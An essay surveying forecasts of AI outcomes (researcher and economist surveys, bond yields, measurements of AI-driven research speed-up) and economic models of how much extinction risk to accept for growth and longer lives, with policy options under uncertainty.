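Many people have estimated the probability of different AI outcomes, but averaging their estimates can be misleading. If half of a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other half puts it at 90%, the average is 46%, which nobody on the panel believes.

Averaging forecasts can also hide whether a panel's members are undecided or disagree with each other. Suppose every member of one panel gives triumph 45%, ruin 45% and a middling future 10%. On a second panel, half the members give triumph 90% and a middling future 10%, and the rest give ruin 90% and a middling future 10%. Both panels average 45%, 45% and 10%, but only the first panel's members have forecasts with two peaks, at triumph and ruin.

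Published lists of extinction estimates look more like the divided panel. The one that Amadori and colleagues reproduce includes 0% from LeCun, 50% from Hinton and 80% from Dan Hendrycks, who drafted an AI safety bill. Hendrycks had said 20% two years earlier, so one person's estimate can move most of the way from one camp to the other. The lists also don't show how each person divides the remaining probability among other outcomes, so LeCun's 0% could go with expecting either modest change or paradise.

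### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Finding out whether individuals expect both extremes requires asking each of them about the whole range of outcomes. Grace, Stewart and colleagues did this in October 2023, when they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a weaker assumption than superintelligence, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, gives the results from 2,704 answers in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

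| Long-run outcome | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 9% | 5% |

Both columns peak at "on balance good" and decline on either side. On average, respondents gave a combined 32% to the two extremes and 68% to the three milder outcomes.

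Even if the average forecast has one peak, many individual forecasts could have two, one at each extreme. About 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, but this includes anyone who gave each as little as 1%. Only one respondent in ten put 25% or more on the extremely bad outcome, so at most a tenth can have put that much on both extremes. At most 38% can have put 10% or more on both. The typical AI researcher in 2023 therefore did not have a strongly two-peaked forecast, though a sizeable minority may have had a weaker version of one.

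Survey respondents had to decide for themselves where "on balance good" stops and "extremely good" starts, and the example they saw for the top category was rapid growth in human flourishing. A paradise confined to the solar system would surely belong in that category, despite its tiny score on the linear scale. The survey is therefore evidence against two peaks in how good people expect the future to be by ordinary standards, but it has little bearing on Dichotomy.

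Respondents also disagreed widely. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16%. A separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked, so the difference between 5% and 10% probably means very little.

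AI researchers were split on whether the transition would be unstable. The survey asked about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% of those asked thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and 24% gave it about even odds. A respondent could accept the argument and still expect a moderately good outcome.

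Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and their views may differ from those of the rest, although Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found none large enough to matter much. The survey's age is a bigger problem. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If opinions can change that much in about a year, the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what AI researchers think at the end of 2026.

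### What economists expect from rapid progress

In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put three futures on one chart (steady growth, abundance and extinction), but the chart doesn't show how likely each one is. The best recent source of probabilities is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), although its questions concern the American economy and not the long-run fate of humanity.

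The survey covered academic economists, staff of leading AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with exceptionally accurate records, and members of the public. Each person forecast the economy as a whole, then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of one-day freelance programming jobs. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

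This design separates two disagreements that usually get mixed up, one about how capable AI will become and the other about what capable AI would do to the economy.

Economists gave an average probability of 61% to moderate or rapid AI progress, and 14% to rapid progress alone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Across all scenarios, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official forecasts. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that economists' median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, while AI experts' were 3.7% and 5.3%. With 3.5% annual growth, the American economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter more than with 2.5%.

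Those forecasts are mild for a world in which machines outdo people at most tasks. In the median forecast, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of that drop to AI. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the 10th and 90th percentiles of the economists' forecast were 45.5% and 61%.

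A median, however, is a poor way to detect two peaks in a forecast. If an economist gives a 45% chance to collapse, a 45% chance to explosive growth and a 10% chance to something ordinary, the median falls inside the ordinary 10%. Someone who gave extinction a 40% chance and normal growth a 60% chance would also report an unremarkable median. The modest growth figures therefore fit the persistence view, but they don't rule out large probabilities of extreme outcomes. The spread is more informative, and Karger and colleagues found that it widened considerably under the rapid scenario.

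They also found more disagreement within each group than between groups. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from what they thought highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon they expected it. Published models differ in the same way. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and another that productivity will grow by more than 18% a year after AGI arrives.

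The case for the mild forecasts is partly historical. Conversable Economist (2026) points out that American growth stayed at its usual rate of about 2% even though computing power became 100 million times cheaper after 1970. But the rapid scenario assumes machines that can do most of what workers do, which no computer in those decades could. Economists who apply the old pattern to this scenario are assuming that the remaining weak links will be hard to remove.

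### What interest rates reveal

Long-term bond prices might contain better information than surveys, because investors lose money if they misjudge the future, while survey respondents lose nothing. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that expecting either extreme should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

If people expect to be far richer in 30 years, an extra dollar then will matter less to them than a dollar now. They will want to borrow and spend today, and lenders will demand a higher return for waiting. Lenders will also demand more if people expect to be dead in 30 years, because no one has a reason to save for a date they don't expect to reach. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) derives both effects from standard theory.

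A simplified calculation shows how large the effect should be. Let *m* be the probability of a middle outcome, in which humanity 30 years from now is neither extinct nor so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing. A bond that pays out in 30 years is useful to its owner only in that case, so investors will pay only *m* times the usual price. Its yearly return must then rise by −ln(*m*)/30.

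| Chance of an ordinary world in 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 points |
| 75% | 0.96 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 7.7 points |

The undecided panel's 45-45-10 forecast would put long-term real interest rates nearly eight percentage points above normal. Rates have not risen by anything close to that. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, and they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

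The real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from roughly 1.5% in January 2023 to roughly 2.5% in 2025. If hope and fear about AI explained the whole one-percentage-point rise, the formula would imply that investors saw about a 26% chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, within 30 years. But heavy government borrowing also raises real rates, and so does borrowing to build data centres, even when the companies expect good profits and nothing more extreme. Expectations of extreme outcomes could therefore explain almost none of the rise.

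The table also shows that the test is a poor guide to moderate probabilities. A 10% chance of an extreme outcome would be alarming if most of it were extinction, but it changes the rate by only about a third of a percentage point, and ordinary economic news can do the same. The rate also doesn't show which extreme investors expect, because it would rise sharply if they were certain of either paradise or extinction.

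Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also disputes the theory's account of how people save, arguing that the effect of growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the goods people already have, each extra dollar is worth less to them as they get richer. If it means new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, a dollar might be worth more in 2050 than today. People would then save for those goods, and interest rates could fall before a boom. Fear of extinction may not make people spend either, because they may plan for the outcome in which they survive.

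*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an opposing effect. Maresca assumes that when AI takes over human work, each household gets control of AI labour partly in proportion to its wealth at that moment. In his model, even moderate versions of this assumption raise interest rates substantially before AI arrives. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

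Investors may also be wrong, and the usual way of correcting a market, betting against it, works badly here. Someone convinced that AI will cause extinction in 2040 can bet on rising rates, but the bet pays only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. The bond market is therefore fairly good evidence that most investors don't hold a strongly two-peaked forecast for the next 30 years, but weaker evidence that such a forecast would be wrong.

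### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Direct evidence about the narrow feedback loop inside AI companies arrived in the autumn of 2026, but it seems to conflict. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, yet in a November interview its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI with helping to make Gemini releases faster (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

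The two statements may be compatible. AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors can matter a great deal to a company without yet making each round of improvement faster than the last. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the remarks to the Financial Times and links them to faster releases as well as better performance. But a company can release models more often without their capabilities improving any faster. Kavukcuoglu was also giving an opinion in an interview, and as the head of a lab he has reasons to sound confident.

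Staff of METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect at Anthropic. They spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, scored on an index that combines many benchmarks, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

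That would be the clearest sign so far of AI speeding up its own development, but the number varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmarks and methods, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the tasks have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Readers also can't check most of what the researchers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

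Five days later, the AI Futures Project drew on METR's work to update its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI now makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (If 80% of a 0.9 increase comes from AI, the multiple is 1 + 0.72.) All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

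Several simple methods support these forecasts. Extending the recent trend in a straight line predicts an automated researcher by the end of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives a date of mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, gives February 2027. These methods are less independent than they look, since nearly all start from data about Anthropic and several rely on the same estimate from METR.

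The estimate also surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. A result that unlikely is as much a reason to suspect the measurement as to revise the model, particularly when the measurement could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same 80% share would make AI's contribution only about 1.3. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong.

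Their forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Revising forecasts in response to evidence is good practice, but the next update will probably move the dates again, either earlier or later.

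### Observations that would favour each view

A research speed-up of 1.7 could be a single jump or part of an explosion, so the next few measurements will matter more than the current one. Suppose AI made research progress 1.2 times as fast as normal in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November, two values that Lifland and colleagues use in their model. The speed-up could then stay at 1.7, grow by another 0.5 every six months, or compound. If it compounded, the gain over normal speed would multiply by 3.5 every six months, as it did when it rose from 0.2 to 0.7.

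| Pattern | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Single jump | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Steady increase | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Compounding gain | 3.5 | 9.6 |

With measurements as rough as METR's, the May reading might not distinguish a single jump from a steady increase. Compounding would be clear by November 2027. It would support the instability view most strongly if it appeared at several companies and continued without a matching rise in their chip supply, since that would suggest the software loop can sustain itself.

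A second indicator is the gap between companies. If small leads are decisive, the leader should pull further ahead of its rivals as AI takes over more of the research. Rivals that stayed only a few months behind could still be dangerously far behind in capability, because AI would speed up everyone's work and each month would bring more progress. A gap that shrank in both capability and time would favour the persistence view.

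Growth figures will take longer to become useful for telling the outcomes apart. American growth above 6% for several years, outside a recovery from recession, would exceed the median forecasts of both economists and AI experts for the rapid scenario. If growth were 2% while AI clearly outperformed people at most jobs, that would confirm that weak links hold back output, but not that the AI was safe.

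Repeating the five-outcome survey and publishing each respondent's full answer would provide the most useful new evidence about beliefs in the two extremes. Readers could then count how many people gave probabilities with two peaks, one toward each extreme. If long-term real interest rates rose by several percentage points without a surge in public borrowing or ordinary investment to explain it, that would suggest investors had begun to doubt that the outcome would be moderate.

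The persistence view also implies a prediction about institutions that benchmarks and prices cannot test. At some point a government may order a leading AI company to stop training or withdraw a powerful system, even though this would badly hurt the company and perhaps weaken the government's own armed forces. If the company obeys, and a court or an election can later reverse the order, that would be better evidence for persistence than another decade of 2% growth.

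## How much extinction risk people should accept for cures and growth

If two governments both expected superintelligence to bring an 80% chance of abundance and a 20% chance of extinction, one might go ahead and the other refuse because they disagreed about how much abundance is worth. Economists have standard tools for weighing such a gamble, but the results depend heavily on a few assumptions about what people value.

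### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year it runs. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep their new level of consumption forever. Jones chose the 1% for illustration.

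To put a value on life in the model, Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and being dead has a value of 0, then with logarithmic utility a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 6 + ln *c*. Each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to that value, however rich people already are.

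If *g* is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, the chance of survival is e^(−δ*T*) and consumption grows to e^(*gT*). The expected value of running the AI for *T* years is

e^(−δ*T*) × (6 + *gT*)

One more year adds *g* to the value of life, but it also brings a chance δ of losing all of that value, which is now 6 + *gT*. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = 1/δ − 6/*g*

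With Jones's numbers, this is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. If the yearly risk were 2%, the formula would give 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never switch the AI on.

Society should accept much less risk if extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. Economists measure how fast it does so with a number called curvature, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*. The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to today's value of 6 and the second adds 0.25, and the total can never exceed 7, however much consumption grows. The stopping rule becomes 7*c* − 1 = *g*/δ = 10, so society should stop when consumption is 57% higher than today. That takes about 4.5 years, and the chance of survival is 96%.

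| Years of running the AI | Chance of survival | Consumption | Expected value, curvature 1 | Expected value, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 96% | 1.6 | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| 20 | 82% | 7.4 | 6.55 | 5.62 |
| 40 | 67% | 55 | 6.70 | 4.68 |
| 60 | 55% | 403 | 6.59 | 3.84 |

With a curvature of 2, even the best choice is only about 1% better than leaving the AI off, and running it for 40 years loses more than a fifth of the value people started with.

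Jones thinks the higher curvatures are more plausible, and much of economics uses them. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) said he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, so his own utility could not be logarithmic. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same threshold in a model where extinction risk builds up as consumption grows. When curvature is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

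People also have different amounts to gain. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should want to run the AI for about 11 years, and someone who consumes twice the average should not want to run it at all. Most people in the world are poorer than the average American, so if everyone voted, they might accept more risk than in Jones's calculation.

Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, points out that Jones's first model assumes the economy would not grow without AI. If it would instead grow by 2% a year, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the planner never switches it on.

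### Why cures change the answer

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2%. Society either adopts AI for good or never does, and adopting it brings a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
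| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200 in the model, justifies about six times as much risk. Extra consumption soon adds little to people's well-being, but a year of life saved from cancer is worth as much as a year lost to AI. In his talk, Jones described the first trade as lives against consumption and the second as "lives versus lives". He had thought he might accept a risk of half a percent, and the result made him wonder whether he should accept 25%.

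The 25% comes from a short calculation. In the model, the value of future benefits shrinks by 2% a year. Half of that is the death rate, and the other half is a discount on later years, after an allowance for births. Halving the death rate reduces the shrinkage to 1.5% a year, which makes those benefits worth a third more in total. The longer lives alone would therefore justify a 25% risk of losing everything.

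The result therefore depends on the guess about medicine. If AI cut the death rate by a tenth instead of a half, the highest acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 would be about 10%. The discount rate matters just as much. When Jones lowers it enough that the value placed on the future falls by 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even at a curvature of 3. Part of this comes from population growth, because people in the model live longer while the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

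### The best time to launch for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine improves greatly.

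He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If people instead valued each year 3% less than the one before, the limit would fall from 97% to about 44%, because years more than a century away would count for almost nothing.

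Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the best waiting time in some of his cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
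| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, people should wait longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done.

The model's best policy is to launch while the risk that everyone dies is still substantial. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it is about 19% after 9.4 years. Waiting another year would reduce it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during that year, and each of them would have had an 81% chance of a very long life if the launch had gone ahead. The gain and loss from waiting are then about equal, so the best time to launch is at 9.4 years.

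Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. If so, the best plan in most of his cases is to reach AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

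### Whether the choice is now or never

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They argue that a rushed superintelligence would kill the sick people it was supposed to save, and that researchers can develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without it, helped by AI built for narrow medical tasks. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in case later medicine can revive them, although nobody has revived a preserved human brain.

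The objection is strongest against the 97% limit, which compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's timing model already allows people to wait, and he agrees that better medicine would make waiting less harmful. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would do less harm than waiting 10 years does today. Better medicine also lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's second model. If ordinary medicine would cut the death rate by a quarter, half the reduction AI would achieve, the highest risk worth taking at a curvature of 2 falls from 29% to about 18%.

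Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to want superintelligence eventually, so much of the disagreement is about how long to wait and how much safer waiting would make superintelligence. But some disagreement would remain even if they agreed on the odds. In Bostrom's model without discounting, launching at once is still the best choice if the risk is 95% and safety research makes no progress. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "madness" to accept that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and gamble anyway. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they want to put those families in danger for a possible cure.

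### Whose lives the models count

Life expectancy is an average, so it can be high even when most people die early. Bostrom writes in a footnote that his risk of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Suppose a treatment would kill 97% of people today and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so the treatment would pass his simplest test, but hardly anyone would approve of it. Jones similarly warns that his own model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. The many people who think extinction is much worse should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

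People who don't yet exist make a larger difference. Suppose that for each person alive today, the future holds another 10,000 years of life that extinction would prevent, and that these years would happen with or without superintelligence. Launching is then worthwhile only if

(1 − *x*) × 11,400 > 10,040

which requires a risk below 12%. With a million future years per person, the limit is about 0.14%. The calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise be safe. If superintelligence is also the best protection against engineered diseases and nuclear war, as Bostrom suggests it might be, never building it would put future people at risk too.

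Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that his conclusions are incomplete without them. This doesn't satisfy Häggström, who in *full speed ahead* reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" under present circumstances. A government might still find Bostrom's approach useful, because voters are people who already exist, but it would have to give some weight to their wish for their grandchildren and humanity to survive.

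### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the far future.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the risk from AI with other risks that people pay to reduce. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide how safe to make roads or how clean to make the air. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim 4% was the right amount, but thinks the comparison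 suggests people would pay a lot to reduce a similar risk from AI.

How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In his main case, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year, which adds up to about 1.6 years' output over the decade and cuts the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people now alive. If they also cared about one future generation as large as their own, the best annual spending would rise to 29.5% of output.

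Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did too little to reduce it. The average is therefore less reliable than the more modest conclusion in his talk that $100 billion a year, or about 0.3% of American output, would be easy to justify. He guessed that the world was spending about $1 billion.

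A pause can also reduce risk, but it delays the benefits of AI. In Houlden's extension, a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% can raise the value of the future by as much as 3.3%. In most of the cases he tries, however, the delay slightly lowers that value overall.

### What a likely middle outcome does to the gamble

These models mostly assume that AI brings either triumph or extinction. But AI may turn out to be an ordinary technology that leaves growth at 2% and lifespans unchanged. In Jones's second model with a curvature of 2, a world with 10% growth and half the death rate is worth about 1.4 times as much as this ordinary world. An 80% chance of triumph and a 20% chance of extinction is worth 0.8 × 1.4, or about 1.1 times as much as the ordinary world, so people should accept the gamble.

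If the risk of extinction stays at 20% but the chance of triumph falls to 20%, leaving a 60% chance of the ordinary outcome, the gamble is worth only about 0.88, and people should refuse it. In most cases they would risk extinction and end up with the life they could have had anyway. With these values, the gamble is worthwhile only if triumph is at least 2.4 times as likely as extinction, however likely the ordinary outcome is.

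A middle outcome can also make the gamble more attractive if it reduces the chance of extinction rather than the chance of triumph. If an AI with the wrong goals would probably let people live, as some of the writers Bostrom cites suggest, the chance of extinction might be 5% instead of 20%. The benefit would be smaller if the survivors had no control over their future and valued such a life much less than an ordinary one.

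The decision could be close, judging by the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The mean probability they gave to an extremely good outcome was about 2.6 times the mean for an extremely bad one, which just passes the test. The ratio of the medians was only 2, which fails it. This comparison treats all the milder outcomes as equal to a world without superintelligence, although respondents expected some of them to be better and others worse.

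## How to plan under each view, and without knowing which is right

Even after a government has settled how much risk to accept, it must choose policies before anyone knows whether the transition is unstable. Some policies help in one case and hurt in the other. If a licensing law leaves three companies with the most capable models, for example, inspectors have only three companies to watch, but those companies gain power over everyone who needs their products.

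### Acting before the turning point

If small differences grow, the outcome is easiest to change early, so people who hold the instability view want to act while the evidence is still thin. They would also give up a lot for a delay or a treaty that lowered the odds of ruin, and Jones's model of dangerous AI suggests that even people who care only about themselves might do the same.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should shift almost anyone's policy views, whatever their current position. They conclude that safety work and avoiding global coordination failures deserve extra weight. Developers racing to be first would spend less on safety and be less willing to wait for tests. Superintelligence might also help someone invent a weapon that is cheap to build and able to destroy humanity, and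 containing it could take unprecedented surveillance and cooperation.

Two people who both expect instability can support opposite policies. Bostrom and colleagues mention strengthening global institutions as one option, and letting one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to stabilise the world as another. Someone who fears losing control of AI will want a treaty that stops everyone, while someone who mainly fears a rival government will want their own country to win. Trying to win makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds.

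A pause is hard to design. The essay about 2030 on Windows on Theory lists six activities that a pause might cover, from training larger models to running existing ones. If companies can't train new models but can still sell old ones, they may race for customers before the pause ends. If a treaty sets a limit on capability, countries may race to get as close to it as possible. Inspectors could also struggle to tell training from ordinary use.

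A pause lowers the odds of a bad outcome only if people use the time well. The essay finds the想 most convincing argument for a pause to be that safety research could catch up. It is less sure that society would use the time to adapt, since governments responded to Covid-19 within weeks but have been slow on climate change.

### Resilience instead of restriction

People who hold the persistence view worry more about what the restrictions would do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast non-proliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, with resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and keep working. Examples of non-proliferation include export controls, licences and a ban on publishing models that anyone can download.

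They think non-proliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce the limits. The limits would also make society brittle. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on keeping a model secret might have no other defence ready when someone stole it.

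Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put defences where the harm would occur. For example, restrictions on dangerous biological materials work against a terrorist whether the instructions came from an AI or a library. They also want governments to strengthen safety nets and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

They think regulation is compatible with AI adoption. After the American aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Governments can also adopt AI too fast, as New York City did with a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

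Resilience only works if there is a chance to recover, as when a city rebuilds its computer systems after an attack. After a successful AI takeover, humanity couldn't recover and improve its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that scenario as speculative, and their advice depends on that judgement being right.

The Windows on Theory essay takes a position between the two. It predicts that downloadable models will keep improving, so companies won't always be able to keep dangerous biological advice from the public. It favours using restrictions to gain time for physical defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A pause could spread power as well as concentrate it. The essay praises a plan from the AI Futures Project that combines a pause with complete openness about research and wide access to AI.

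### Decisions that nobody can reverse

People who worry most about lock-in instead prioritize delaying permanent decisions, or improving the ones that can't wait. The choice of policy then depends on whether survival is all that matters for the long run.

Bostrom suggests that people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests it by splitting the effect of an action into two parts.

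Let *Px* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action *x*, and let *Kx* be the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *Pb* and *Kb* are the same quantities for a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action raises expected value by *PxKx* − *PbKb*, which equals

(*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*)

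The part before the plus sign is the existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The rest is the trajectory impact, the gain from making the surviving future better. If Dichotomy is true, all the surviving futures that people can bring about are almost equally good. *Kx* is then close to *Kb*, so the trajectory impact nearly disappears and Maxipok is sound advice.

MacAskill and Assadi give a case in which it is bad advice. In their example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

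| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the world government reduces expected value by 0.04. It is still worth having under Maxipok, which counts only the extra chance of survival. If the government removed a risk of more than 5%, it would also increase expected value.

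The answer also depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose the treaty included a clause that dissolved the government once the danger had passed, and the clause had a 90% chance of working. Ignoring the short period before it took effect, the expected loss would fall from 5% to 0.5%. The world government would then be worth 0.995, which is more than the alternative. It would be worth more than the alternative as long as the clause had more than an 80% chance of working.

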